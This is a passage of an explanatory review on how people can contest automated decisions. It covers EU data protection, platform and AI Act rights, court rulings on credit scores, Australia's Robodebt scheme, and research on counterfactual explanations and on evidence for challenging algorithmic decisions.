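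### A say beforehand or a review afterwards

The idea that people should be able to intervene from the start comes largely from Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*. Marco Almada, a legal scholar, began with the European right to have a person intervene in an automated decision. He found it unclear whether the right covered only decisions with no human involvement or also those that software effectively shapes. He also found that even people who clearly had the right might lack the information to use it, or get a biased human reviewer. Almada concluded that the means of contesting a decision must be a requirement at every stage of a system's life, an approach called contestability by design. People would be able to dispute a system's assumptions and design choices before it was used to make decisions about anyone, for example through a representative group that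 takes part in the design.

For example, the software in scan cars might count any vehicle that stands still for five minutes as parked, including delivery vans that are unloading. Delivery drivers who had a say while the city was drawing up the rules might get an exemption for everyone who is unloading. If they can only appeal, each driver has to object to each fine, and winning cancels only that fine.

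Early involvement also has weaknesses, and taking part doesn't entitle anyone to a particular result. The participants may not resemble the people the city later fines, and they have to argue about what might happen, while a driver with a fine has a photograph and a date. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* relates this to the Collingridge dilemma, which holds that a technology is easiest to change early on, when its effects are hard to foresee, and hardest to change once they are obvious. This is a good reason to allow both early involvement and later appeals. An appeal can reveal problems nobody foresaw, but that helps in future cases only if the organisation changes the rule as well as the one decision.

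A middle option is to correct a decision while it is being made. In a separate article, Lyons, Velloso and Miller (2021) suggest letting people check and correct the information a system has used, which might also reduce the need for appeals. The tool that Hirsch and colleagues designed for psychotherapists offered them something similar. A benefit claimant could, for example, correct a wrong address or income figure before the department stops the payments.

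### The European rights

Three EU laws give people ways to challenge or question decisions of this kind. Most of these rights apply after the decision.

| Provision | Decisions covered | Who has to respond | What a person can get |
|---|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22(3) | Solely automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects, where the basis is a contract or explicit consent | The organisation responsible for the processing | Human intervention, a chance to give their view, and a chance to contest |
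| Digital Services Act, Article 20 | A platform's action against content or accounts for illegality or breach of its terms | The platform | A free internal review with reasons |
| Digital Services Act, Article 21 | The same | A certified independent body, with the platform taking part | A ruling that isn't binding |
| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on the output of most high-risk systems listed in the Act's Annex III | The organisation using the system | An explanation |

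The GDPR gives people an explicit right to contest only some automated decisions. Article 22 gives people a general right not to be subject to solely automated decisions with serious effects, but allows such decisions if they are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. The right "to express his or her point of view and to contest the decision" in Article 22(3) applies to the contract and consent exceptions. Where a law authorises the automation, as it may for taxes or benefits, that law must provide suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. A claimant's right to appeal against a benefit decision will therefore usually come from national administrative law.

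The word "solely" in Article 22 also leaves out any decision in which a person has a real part. *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority (AEPD), recommends judging this by the person's authority, competence, capacity, diligence and independence. An employee who approves every output without looking would do badly on most of these. But an organisation that wants to avoid Article 22 still has an incentive to add a reviewer, and Green's evidence on human overseers suggests that many reviewers won't protect the people affected.

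Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest can't be reduced to human intervention or to a general objection. Article 22(3) of the GDPR supports this reading by listing human intervention and contesting separately. If an official reviews a driver's case but never responds to the driver's argument, there has been human intervention, but it is doubtful whether the driver has been able to contest the decision.

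### Two rulings on credit scores

On 7 December 2023, the EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in a case about SCHUFA, Germany's main credit agency. A lender had refused a woman a loan after SCHUFA supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and asked it to erase some of it. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it was calculated, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It said it only supplied information, and that its customers made the decisions.

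The Court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to offer a contract. Otherwise, the Court reasoned, people would fall into a gap. The agency could refuse to explain because it hadn't decided anything, and the lender couldn't explain a score that it hadn't calculated. The ruling doesn't specify how much reliance counts as strong, so national courts have to settle that case by case. It does make it harder to avoid Article 22 by pointing to a person at the end of the process. Foxglove could not prove that the UK benefits algorithm decided anything, but on the Court's reasoning the useful question would be how far caseworkers relied on its scores. (The UK has left the EU, and SCHUFA's scores went to a separate company, so this is an analogy.)

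The second ruling, on 27 February 2025, concerned what the company has to explain. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. Article 15 of the GDPR entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in such decisions. The Court held that the company must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to their data. A complicated formula or a detailed description of every step isn't enough, but it might be enough to tell the customer how far different data would have changed the result.

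That suggestion is close to a counterfactual explanation. The Court linked the right to an explanation with the right to contest, since people can't dispute a decision they don't understand. But Lyons and colleagues note that counterfactual explanations are unlikely to contain enough information to contest a decision in court. A customer who learns that two more years at the same address would have got them the contract still doesn't know whether the company had the right address.

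The ruling also limits companies' use of trade secrets to withhold information, which had blocked the woman's request in the SCHUFA case. A company that claims secrecy must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or the court, which then weighs the company's interest against the customer's. A national law can't rule out access in every case where it would expose a trade secret.

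In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewording Article 22 to let companies rely on the contract exception even where a person could have made the decision.

### Complaints against platforms

The Digital Services Act, which has applied in full since February 2024, is much more specific than the GDPR. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain, free of charge, when a platform removes or demotes a post, suspends an account or cuts off someone's earnings because of illegal content or a breach of its terms. People who reported a post can also complain if the platform left it up. The platform must reverse wrong decisions, explain its answers and have qualified staff supervise the process rather than rely on software alone. The smallest companies are mostly exempt.

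A user who is still dissatisfied can take the dispute to any independent body that a national regulator has certified under Article 21. The body normally has 90 days to rule, or up to 180 in complicated cases. It can charge users at most a nominal fee, and the platform pays the costs if the user wins. A user who loses doesn't have to pay the platform's costs unless they clearly acted in bad faith. The main weakness is that the platform doesn't have to accept the ruling, though it must take part in good faith.

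These rights cover penalties, not ordinary ranking. The Facebook users whose friends' posts never reached them would have had no grounds for complaint under Article 20, because Facebook had only ranked other posts higher and had not acted against their friends' posts as illegal or contrary to its terms.

*Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes the distinction that legal scholars Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban draw between contestation rules and contestation standards. A rule sets out in advance how people complain and how soon they get an answer, while a standard grants the right to contest a decision and leaves the details to others. The Digital Services Act is close to a rule and the GDPR to a standard. A standard can cover a loan, a job application and an insurance quote without a separate procedure for each, but it leaves much of the design to the company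 whose decision is in dispute. Kaminski has questioned whether a company whose interests differ from its users' will provide a fair process.

### The AI Act's explanation, and when it starts

Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions that a human helped to make, which the GDPR's right often doesn't cover. If an organisation bases a decision on the output of a high-risk system, in areas such as hiring, credit or public benefits, the person affected can ask for a clear explanation of the system's role and the main elements of the decision. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. The right applies only where EU law doesn't already provide one. It doesn't entitle the person to a new decision, so its main use is to help them begin a challenge under another law.

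The EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026 with *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the AI Omnibus. The obligations for the high-risk systems in Annex III will now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, as National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports. For AI in products such as medical devices and toys, the date is 2 August 2028. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the delay to late technical standards and slow progress in setting up national authorities.

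The amended *Article 113* postpones Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX, so on a literal reading the right to an explanation has applied since 2 August 2026. However, Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and Article 6, which determines which systems are high-risk, is in the postponed part. An organisation asked for an explanation in December 2026 would probably reply that no system legally counts as high-risk yet. Many older systems may stay outside the high-risk rules for longer, because the rules apply to systems already on the market before the new dates only if their design later changes significantly. Systems meant for public authorities have a separate deadline.

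The delay also affects Article 27, the Act's nearest equivalent to Almada's proposal. The article requires public bodies, and some companies, to assess a high-risk system's effects on fundamental rights before they start using it. The assessment has to cover who might suffer harm, how people will oversee the system and what complaint mechanism will exist. Because Article 27 is in Section 3 of Chapter III, it doesn't apply until December 2027.

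### Australia: winning appeals against a system that continues

Australia has no equivalent of Article 22, and its principle of contestability is voluntary. The Law Council of Australia argued in its response to the 2019 consultation that proper contestability requires enforceability. A 2024 amendment to the Privacy Act, due to take effect on 10 December 2026, will require organisations to disclose in their privacy policies when they use computer programs for significant decisions, but it won't give people a right to contest those decisions.

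Decisions by government agencies are different, because people can usually ask a tribunal to review them. Robodebt, a welfare debt scheme that compared benefit payments with tax records and sent out debt notices, tested how much protection this gives. Collins, Redström and Rozendaal (2024) report in *The Right to Contestation* that the government removed human oversight from the scheme in 2016. In many cases, the scheme averaged a person's income over a period instead of checking what they had earned in each part of it.

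Suppose someone earned A$26,000 in the first half of a year, then lost their job and claimed benefits for the second half. Spread over 26 fortnights, the income comes to A$1,000 a fortnight. The calculation would count A$1,000 of income in every fortnight on benefits, when the person had earned nothing, and they would be told to repay money.

Lyons and colleagues explain that the legal fault was that the government should have had to prove a debt existed, but its letters pressed people to prove it didn't. People could appeal to the tribunal, and some won on grounds that applied to the whole scheme. The government cancelled those debts but kept the scheme running. It conceded that the scheme was unlawful and agreed to refund people only after a class action. Many of those affected had never contested their notices.

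The review process worked as intended for the people who used it, but the government didn't have to stop the scheme however many of them won. The AI Now Institute, a research centre in New York, has found governments arguing that they don't need to reform because appeals will correct any errors. Lyons and colleagues call contestation the last line of defence and recommend audits, monitoring and independent oversight as well. The class action achieved what the appeals couldn't because it challenged the scheme itself, which supports the respondents who wanted groups to be able to contest decisions.

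### When several companies supply the parts

A single government ran Robodebt, but when a system has several suppliers, it is less clear who should answer a challenge. Balayn and colleagues call this the "many hands problem".

Suppose one company supplies the scan cars, a second the software that reads the plates, and a third the app through which drivers pay. A driver pays, but the app's record arrives late and the city sends a fine. The driver complains to the city, which can cancel the fine but can't repair the app, so the next driver to use the app gets a fine too. If the city's contracts don't let it see the app company's records, it may not even be able to tell what went wrong.

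European laws differ on who must answer for a decision. The SCHUFA ruling lets people challenge a supplier whose score largely settles the outcome. Article 86 of the AI Act makes the organisation using the system responsible for explaining the decision, which gives people one obvious place to go. The organisation must describe the system's role and the main elements of the decision, but need not give a full account of how the model works. A city could truthfully reply that the software checked the driver's plate against a list of payments and found none, which would tell the driver where to look but not why the payment was missing.

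Making the organisation that uses the system responsible seems the better starting point, because people know who sent the letter. This works only if the organisation can get answers from its suppliers and pass complaints back to them. The AI Act provides some of this by requiring providers of high-risk systems to collect performance data from the organisations that use them. But the data is used to check that the system complies with the Act, not to give the individual driver an answer.

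### Contestation as repair

Owners of physical products have run into a similar problem, because manufacturers now keep part of the product on their own servers. Farmers could replace a broken part on a John Deere tractor, but the tractor wouldn't run until a certified technician approved the repair through the company's software. Some farmers turned to pirated software, and groups of farmers later sued. Collins and colleagues use cases like this to argue that contesting an algorithm's decision is a form of repair, and that people affected by algorithms could borrow from the right-to-repair movement, which campaigns for people's freedom to fix what they own.

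They trace how repair became harder. A blacksmith could see how a steam engine worked. A microchip hid its workings, but each early chip did one fixed job, so a repairer could test it and swap it for another. A connected phone sends much of its work to distant data centres, so opening the case no longer reveals the systems doing that work. The undo button is a familiar repair tool in software, but it reverses the user's own actions, and people also need a way to reverse what a system did to them.

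Collins and colleagues propose a Contestation Café, modelled on the Repair Café, where volunteers help people mend toasters and bicycles. Visitors would bring a decision they think is wrong, and "Fixers" with backgrounds in law, finance, business or design would help them map how it came about and find where to challenge it. Unlike maintenance engineers, who keep a system running, Fixers would question it and sometimes disrupt it. The lesson for designers, they suggest, is modularity. The owner of a modular phone can replace a faulty camera without understanding the rest of the phone. A benefits system built that way might let someone have a wrong income record replaced without disputing the whole score.

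The analogy is weakest on ownership, because a claimant, unlike a farmer with a tractor, owns no part of the model that scored the claim. A Fixer also can't correct a decision on the spot, as a volunteer can mend a toaster, and can only help to persuade an agency that may refuse. Collins and colleagues offer the café as a design speculation and give no results from running one. The Fixer is probably the most realistic part of the proposal, since charity workers and lawyers already did similar work for the people Karusala and colleagues studied in India and Boston.

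### Challenges on the system's own terms

Whoever runs a contestable system usually also decides what counts as a valid challenge. A city's form for disputing a parking fine might let drivers tick "I had paid" or "this isn't my car", but not "the city shouldn't photograph every car on my street". In 2020, British students protested against an algorithm that had determined their exam grades, with signs reading "Your algorithm does not know me". An appeal that only checked whether the algorithm had processed a student's data correctly would not have addressed that objection.

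Contestability can strengthen a system that people want removed. Under Alfrink and colleagues' framework, staff learn from successful objections and correct recurring errors. This suits a driver who wants accurate fines, but a resident who opposes the cars altogether and objects to every fine ends up helping the city improve the system.

Many designers accept the criticism and respond with agonism. Collins and colleagues draw on the political theorist Chantal Mouffe, who describes a "conflictual consensus" in which people share principles but disagree about what they mean. They suggest that designers treat every system as broken from the start and expect people to keep arguing about it, rather than present it as a solution. Alfrink, Keller and colleagues (2024), in *Envisioning Contestability Loops*, explore a related metaphor for public AI, the "Agonistic Arena", and observe that practitioners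 have evaluated little of the existing research on contestable AI.

This only partly meets the objection. A consensus on principles still excludes people who reject the principles, and a city that organises the arena can also decide what to do with the arguments it hears. *Contestation in artificial intelligence as a practice* describes the difficulty from inside a German project to develop AI for police intelligence. Ethicists and legal scholars made up a third of the consortium and attended many of the technical meetings. The paper, written by people who worked on the project, acknowledges that their closeness to the developers affected how much room there was for contestation, and that involving people in design doesn't automatically make software better.

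They therefore list rejecting AI among the practices of contestation, and propose that an assessment of any system should cover whether people can contest its use at all, as well as its individual decisions. For the scan cars, that would mean deciding before the first fine is issued who can withdraw the cars and on what grounds, and giving that power to someone outside the department that collects the fines.

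## What information shows that a decision is wrong?

Someone who wants a refused loan or a stopped payment reversed, but doesn't object to the system as a whole, needs to show that this one decision was wrong. Research on explaining algorithms offers plenty of advice on getting a better result next time, but much less on showing that a decision was wrong.

### Advice for next time

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed counterfactual explanations in 2017, and they have since become the standard way to explain a model's decision to the person it affects. An algorithm tries out altered versions of the person's data and looks for the one closest to the original that gets a different decision:

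find x′ as close as possible to x, such that decision(x′) ≠ decision(x)

Here x is the list of facts about the person, such as income, age and debts. The search only needs to feed data into the model and read its output, so it works on models that nobody can interpret. Most people find the result easy to understand. But the search needs a measure of closeness, and there is no obvious way to compare a year of age with a thousand dollars of debt.

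Researchers on algorithmic recourse, such as Ustun, Spangher and Liu (2019), who studied linear models, want advice that people can act on. Telling a job applicant that being three years younger would have got them an interview is useless, so the search for a counterfactual has to leave out facts that people can't change. Even a counterfactual that does this describes a different set of facts without explaining how to bring it about. A loan applicant who earns more will probably save more too, so the easiest way to get approved may not lead to the set of facts closest to their current one. Some researchers therefore model how the facts affect one another and look for the action that takes the least effort instead.

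Recourse assumes that the decision was right, as Karusala and colleagues pointed out. *Counterfactual Explanations and the Scope of Contestability* (Huang and Grote, 2026) describes recourse as cooperative and forward-looking. The applicant accepts that the model's decision was correct and that the lender's advice is honest, and tries to change their circumstances. Contestation is adversarial and concerns a past decision that the applicant thinks was a mistake, which the lender may prefer that nobody finds.

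Wachter and colleagues thought counterfactuals would also help people contest decisions, because they point to the facts that mattered. The philosophers Huang and Grote doubt that this works without a good deal of extra help, as do Freiesleben, Meding and König (2026) in *Explainable AI Isn't Enough! Rethinking Algorithmic Contestability*. Both papers rely on argument and worked examples, not trials of real people challenging decisions.

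### Wrong by which standard?

Freiesleben and colleagues start from what the decision-maker wants to know, which it usually can't observe. A bank wants to know whether an applicant will repay, and a school whether a student cheated. This unknown is written as y, so y = 1 for an applicant who will repay and y = 0 for one who won't. They then distinguish three decisions that people tend to confuse.

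| Decision | The lender approves if | Why it can still misjudge the applicant |
|---|---|---|
| Normatively correct | y = 1 | It can't, by definition |
| Epistemically correct | p(x) > τ | The applicant may defy the odds |
| Actual | p̂(x̃) > τ | The model's estimate may also be off, or the recorded facts false |

In the middle row, x stands for the true facts about the applicant, and p(x) is the real probability that someone with those facts repays. The threshold τ (tau) reflects how much risk of error the lender accepts. "Epistemically" means that the decision is right given those facts. In practice, the lender doesn't know p and doesn't always know x, so it uses a model's estimate, p̂, and the information in its files, x̃.

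Suppose a lender approves loans only when its model estimates a probability of repayment above 0.80, and it rejects an applicant, Ines, whose estimate is 0.74. If that estimate were exactly right, 74 of every 100 applicants like Ines would repay a loan, and the lender would reject all 100. All 100 rejections would be epistemically correct, but 74 would be normatively wrong because those applicants would have repaid. The lender may have good reason to be this strict, because one default can cost more than several loans earn. So even if most applicants just under the threshold would have repaid, that doesn't show that the lender broke its own rule.

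Freiesleben and colleagues call a decision "normatively correct" when it fits the decision-maker's own aims, whether or not those aims are good. They chose this standard because most disputes never reach a court. In a loan dispute, the applicant has to persuade the lender, and a lender that is serious about its own rules should concede when it sees that it has misapplied them. This standard leaves out some of the most important objections. A student may think that schools shouldn't punish the use of AI in exams, or that a school accepting a 20% risk of false accusations has set the wrong threshold. A model can also be perfectly accurate about its data and still reproduce the discrimination in it.

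### Why explanations find errors only nearby

The hope that explanations would expose mistakes goes back to a 2018 argument by the legal scholars Andrew Selbst and Solon Barocas. People compare an explanation of how the model behaves with their common sense, and a clash suggests that something is wrong. Freiesleben and colleagues ask how much a clash proves, on the generous assumption that common sense is right.

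Their example uses a well-known set of German credit records, with 20 facts about each of 1,000 borrowers. They trained a decision tree, a model that sorts people through a series of yes-or-no questions, and searched for counterfactuals. The model rejected one applicant who asked to borrow 1,344 but would have approved the loan if the applicant had asked for 1,382. This goes against common sense, because two nearly identical applicants should get the same answer and asking for more money shouldn't help.

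The model rejected the applicant's loan of 1,344 but would have approved one of 1,382, so something has clearly gone wrong. The applicant can't tell which decision is the mistake, because the counterfactual fits two explanations equally well. Perhaps the model should have approved the loan of 1,344. Or perhaps it should have rejected the loan of 1,382 as well, in which case the applicant got the right decision and the mistake would have favoured somebody else.

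Freiesleben and colleagues prove the point with a toy example. Each person has a score, x, between 0 and 1, which equals their true probability of repaying, and the lender's threshold is 0.5. The model estimates this probability as 2x for scores below 0.5 and as 2 − 2x for the rest. Someone with a score of 0.20 gets an estimate of 0.40 and is rejected, while someone with 0.26 gets 0.52 and is approved. Their true probabilities are 20% and 26%, so the lender should have rejected both, though the person at 0.20 might feel cheated.

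LIME, another popular method, has the same weakness. It samples the model's output for people similar to the applicant and fits a straight line through the results to show which facts raise or lower the estimate. For someone with a score of 0.60 in the toy model, the line slopes downward, so a better score appears to reduce the chance of approval. A better score should not do that, and the estimate of 0.80 is indeed wrong. But the model correctly approves this person and everyone with a score within 0.1 of theirs, so the probability error LIME reveals does not affect any decision in that range.

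A method called Anchors looks for a few conditions that almost guarantee a particular decision, whatever the other inputs are. In a smaller tree trained on the German data, a loan term above 31.5 months and certain codes for the state of the borrower's current account were enough for rejection. The tree rejected all 83 borrowers in the training data who met these conditions. Someone who believes that healthy savings justify a long loan would object, and ten of the 83 had such savings. If that belief is correct, the tree misjudged all ten, but this doesn't show whether it misjudged any of the other 73. Freiesleben and colleagues' example borrower was a good credit risk, but nothing in the anchor would have proved it.

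Common sense is also often wrong, which weakens this evidence further. For example, a lender can treat a 17-year-old and an 18-year-old differently for legal reasons. Very high incomes sometimes come from irregular work, so a higher income may mean a lower chance of repayment.

Most models also make mistakes somewhere, so finding one near a particular person is not very surprising. This is especially true of the decision tree behind the 1,344 example, which Freiesleben and colleagues deliberately let grow without limit. It classified about 68% of the test cases correctly, while approving everyone would have been correct for about 70%. They also computed counterfactuals for every rejected applicant and reported the most striking one, which needed the smallest change. The example shows that such absurdities occur, but not how often real lenders' models produce them.

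### Evidence about the applicant's own case

Freiesleben and colleagues identify three kinds of evidence that bear on the decision itself: false input data, equally good models that give different results, and relevant facts that the model did not use.

False data is the easiest kind of error to understand. A lender's file may contain an old job, a debt entered twice, or a court judgment against somebody else with the same name. People rarely notice these errors because they usually know only what they typed into the form. Suppose the lender's file lists Ines's income as €2,300 a month because it omits her second employer, but she earns €3,200. With the correct figure, the same model estimates her probability of repayment at 0.83, which is above 0.80, so she should have the loan by the lender's own rule.

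This argument works only if the model decides correctly when it has the right data. But a lender that denied this would be saying that it doesn't trust the model it uses to turn people down. To make the argument, Ines needs to know what income was recorded and what the model would do with the true one. Freiesleben and colleagues therefore propose "what-if access", which would let people test a limited number of alternative inputs. Australia's Robodebt scheme went wrong in much the same way, because it used averaging to calculate fortnightly incomes that people had never had.

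Suppose that €2,300 was correct, so the 0.74 stands. Ines might still object that the lender could easily have ended up with a different model. Some of the choices developers make when building a model are arbitrary, such as the random numbers that start the training. Different choices can produce models that are equally accurate overall but give different predictions for individual people. Researchers call a collection of such models a Rashomon set, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event.

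Say that the lender trains 100 models by the same process, and that 62 of them reject Ines and 38 approve her. There is a correct decision for her, in the epistemic sense, though nobody knows what it is. If it is rejection, 38 of the models are wrong, and if it is approval, 62 are. Either way, at least 38% of them misjudge her. In general:

probability that the process misjudges the applicant ≥ the smaller of (share of models that approve, share that reject)

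Models' decisions about a person can be widely split because all the estimates are close to the threshold, say between 0.78 and 0.82, or because they are scattered from 0.50 to 0.95. Scattered estimates are more worrying because they mean the data hardly constrains the models' estimates for this person.

The lender shouldn't be free to choose which models to count. Freiesleben and colleagues want it to draw them at random from the plausible, high-performing models, without looking at the applicant's details. A small set of models tends to understate the disagreement, and with a single model the estimate is always zero.

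Freiesleben and colleagues list this among the evidence that can warrant a reversal, but on its own it seems more like a reason to review the decision. The formula gives the same 38% whether 62 models reject Ines or 62 approve her, and the result cannot exceed 50%. If the models still disagreed after the lender corrected her income, a reluctant lender could also cite the 38% against the approval. Ines would be in a slightly awkward position if she used both arguments at once, since she would be asking the lender to trust its model for one and not for the other.

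The remaining evidence consists of facts the model can't take into account. Suppose Ines has a signed contract for a better job that starts next month. The lender's model considers only what is in its files, so its estimate may be exactly right for people with the same file as hers but no longer right for her. Freiesleben and colleagues call such facts overruling evidence. The idea rests on the philosopher Rudolf Carnap's 1947 principle that people should base their beliefs on all the evidence they have. Freiesleben and colleagues prove that if a lender's estimates were perfect, using these facts would not increase its wrong decisions on average and could reduce them.

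But that proof holds only on average, and a new fact can mislead in an individual case. It also assumes that the lender has the extra facts about everybody, whereas applicants who choose what to send will leave out the unflattering parts. The bigger practical difficulty is that the lender has no model that includes job offers, so Ines has to persuade a member of staff that the contract raises her chances enough to matter.

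Loan applicants have a harder time showing that a decision is wrong than people accused of something, because no one yet knows whether the applicants will repay. Drafts, handwritten notes and a document's version history can come close to settling whether a student cheated. A benefit claimant whom a model has flagged for fraud can sometimes prove that the claim was honest, and then the model's estimated probability of fraud hardly matters.

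### Enough for a review or enough for a reversal

Huang and Grote use a lower standard: a decision is contestable if the person has enough information to trigger a review, even if it isn't enough to overturn the decision. They find a single counterfactual explanation unreliable even by this standard. They also consider discrimination, which Freiesleben and colleagues set aside, and counterfactuals have a use there that the toy model doesn't capture.

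Suppose a company's model rejects Kenji, a job applicant, but would have offered him an interview had he been white. He has a complaint, even if every decision about similar people was otherwise sensible. He doesn't need to show that he was the best candidate, because the model depended on something it shouldn't have. The company's explanation may never mention race. One more year of experience might also have got him the interview, and if the software counts that as the smaller change, the explanation will tell him about that instead. Huang and Grote argue that he should be able to rely on any counterfactual that is true of the model, whether or not it involves the smallest change.

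Changing one protected characteristic at a time can miss discrimination. A woman of colour who was refused an interview might still have been refused if only her race or only her gender had been different, but not if she had been a white man. For example, if she scored 0.75 against a threshold of 0.80 and each change added 0.03, she would need both changes to succeed. To rule out discrimination, somebody has to check every combination, and the number of combinations grows quickly. Two protected characteristics need three checks and five need 31, even if each has only one alternative.

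Huang and Grote's real example is Kyle Behm, who had bipolar disorder and whose rejections for low-skilled service jobs led to a discrimination lawsuit over the personality tests employers used to screen applicants. The relevant counterfactual is that a better test result would have got him an interview, but he also had to connect the result to his condition and show that the condition was irrelevant to the work. Reports from earlier jobs helped him do this. Another applicant with the same result and explanation might have had no such reports.

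Huang and Grote's other cases are close to the ones Freiesleben and colleagues describe. In one, a hospital's model predicts that Yaojun is at high risk of chronic fatigue because he is vegan. The prediction is reasonable, since vegan diets tend to contain less iron, but Yaojun has thalassaemia, a blood disorder that tends to leave people with too much iron. Huang and Grote describe this as a pattern that doesn't generalise to him. In Freiesleben and colleagues' terms, his diagnosis is overruling evidence. The counterfactual helps by showing him that the model relied on his diet, but he can use it only if he knows something about iron, anaemia and fatigue.

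Aisha's mortgage application fails because the bank has the wrong ratio of debt to income on file. A counterfactual would reveal the mistake if it mentioned the ratio, since she could see that hers was already low enough. Ines's lender has the wrong income on file. If it said that she would have got the loan with an income of €3,000, she would notice that she already earns more than that. If it said that she would have got the loan by asking for €8,000 instead of €10,000, she would probably just borrow less. Huang and Grote think it is simpler to show people the data and ask whether it is correct, which seems right.

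A lender could also choose the explanation that suits it. Huang and Grote cite the term "explanation hacking" for this. They propose letting people put several questions to the model themselves, much like what-if access, so that Behm could ask about the personality test and about his race. They would also provide a caseworker who knows the law, the field and the model to help people choose their questions well. People may not know which facts matter, just as a patient with a mysterious headache may not think to mention the relevant habit.

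The number of questions has to be limited, because someone with unlimited access could reconstruct the model or infer private information about the people in its training data. Knowing how a model decides also helps people game it, and those with money and education are likely to be better at this. Huang and Grote don't estimate how large these drawbacks would be, and leave open how large would be too large. They argue for trying because the main alternatives, such as having independent institutions certify models in advance, give the individual no role.

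### Who holds the evidence?

The two papers largely agree about what people should be able to obtain, but whether people can obtain it varies with the kind of evidence.

| Evidence | What the applicant may already have | What only the lender has | Likely objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| False data | Payslips, corrected records | The recorded values and the model to rerun | Data and repeated queries may expose trade secrets |
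| Models that disagree | Nothing | The training data and the means to train other models | Each extra model has to meet the same standards of fairness and accountability |
| Neglected facts | Contracts, diagnoses, drafts | Staff with the authority to take them into account | Answering every submission takes time |

According to Freiesleben and colleagues, European data protection law arguably entitles people to most of this already. They read the right to express a point of view, for example, as a right to submit further facts. They add that an organisation should perhaps not automate a decision if it can't afford to support a challenge to it. But Schmude and Yurrita (2025) observe that neither the GDPR nor the Digital Services Act gives developers guidelines for turning its provisions into system requirements. For example, neither law specifies how many alternative incomes Ines may test.

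Obtaining information is only part of proving a claim in court. *Barriers to Evidence in AI-Related Cases and the Privatization of Proof* (2026) finds obstacles throughout the process, from the event to a usable proof. Someone has to notice and record what the system did, often in measurable form. Procedural rules then determine whether the person can get the relevant information from the other side, and rules of evidence determine whether the court will accept the evidence they produce from it. A claimant with the right documents may still lack the money to test the system and reproduce its behaviour, or fail to find an expert independent of the industry. In the cases the paper examines, these barriers frequently decided whether a claim could go ahead, and many cases ended before trial.

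Cases that end early don't show that the claimants were right. Some claims are weak, and a settlement can be a good result for the claimant. Still, people who couldn't gather enough evidence to sue don't appear in court records, so a study of cases probably understates the problem.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't exist. *(Beyond) Reasonable Doubt* (2024) describes how public defenders in the United States, who represent people too poor to hire a lawyer, tried to question forensic software in criminal cases. Some asked for bug reports, details of how developers had built the software, or tests of its performance in conditions like those of their client's case, and learned that nobody had produced them. A right of access doesn't help in these cases, so rules must set out in advance what developers have to test and write down. Ines would have the same trouble if her lender had trained a single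 model and never compared it with another.

*Push and Pushback in Contesting AI*, also from 2026, suggests that groups can partly solve the shortage of resources by sharing collections of documented harms and reusable legal and technical tools, so that each person doesn't have to start from nothing. Sharing works better for some kinds of evidence than others. If one public defender establishes that nobody has tested a program on poor-quality samples, every other defender can use the finding. Ines's payslip is useful only in her own case, though a collection of complaints might show that her lender often misses second jobs.

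People may also need a justification for the decision, which neither a data file nor a set of models contains. In a 2025 position paper listed on Timothée Schmude's *publications* page, Klára Kolářová and Schmude argue that explanations for decision subjects are mostly descriptive and should include justifications too. Ines could learn from a description that her income lowered her score, but she would need a justification to learn why the lender demands a probability of 0.80 and considers that fair. Without it, she can dispute her own probability of 0.74 but has little to go on if she thinks the threshold is the problem.

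Schmude has also helped to design a tool for the sort of helper Huang and Grote have in mind. For *Humans-in-the-Contestability-Loop* (2026), Schmude, Pahr and colleagues worked with social counsellors, who advise people on dealing with welfare agencies, on an interface for understanding and challenging the output of a system that detects welfare fraud. They studied what the counsellors needed to know, turned this into requirements, then designed and evaluated a rough version and a more polished one.

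The counsellors prioritised information about the procedure and tools for exploring the model's predictions interactively. Such tools fit the proposals for what-if access, but procedural information hardly features in the formal accounts, which assume that somebody is already there to receive the evidence. Counsellors also insisted that explanations be short and easy to understand, and that they take account of how clients might feel when reading them. Clients' feelings are easy to overlook when the example is a loan. A claimant reading why a system suspects them of fraud may be frightened or ashamed, and a list of the most incriminating facts, even if accurate, could put them off challenging the decision.

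Explanations helped the counsellors find grounds for a challenge and talk to their clients, and asking questions in conversation made it easier to pursue whatever seemed odd about a case. These findings concern what counsellors want and find useful. They don't establish whether claimants would win more often; testing that would require real cases and an agency willing to take part. Schmude and colleagues also found that human intervention remained crucial, and that a challenge involves the counsellor, the client and the agency. The interface might help a counsellor find a wrong income figure within minutes, but the payments won't resume until someone at the agency accepts the correction.

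## What happens when people challenge decisions in practice?

An appeal lets people submit evidence. Some researchers have run experiments to test whether offering an appeal makes an algorithm's decision seem fairer. Others have talked to people about real appeals, complaints and lawsuits, where the hardest part often comes before anyone looks at the evidence.

### Does an appeal make a decision seem fairer?

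Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios (2020), in *At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants*, ran a large online experiment on different ways to appeal a Facebook account suspension. They measured how fair, accountable and trustworthy participants thought the automated decision was, and how much control participants felt they had. None of the appeal designs improved these ratings compared with offering no appeal, which surprised the researchers.

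The appeals that participants wrote suggest a reason. People disputed the suspension, but they also objected to the goal of moderating content, the use of automation and the inconsistency of the whole system. Reviewing one account again can't settle those complaints, however good the appeal form is.

Yurrita, Draws and colleagues (2023), in *Disentangling Fairness Perceptions in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, got a result that looks more encouraging. They told 267 people about Kim, a fictional customer whose loan application a bank had rejected with the help of an algorithm, and asked how fair this was. Each person read one of 24 versions of the story, which varied in four ways:

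- Explanation: the bank either gave no reasons, or said how much each fact had counted and what would have got the loan approved.
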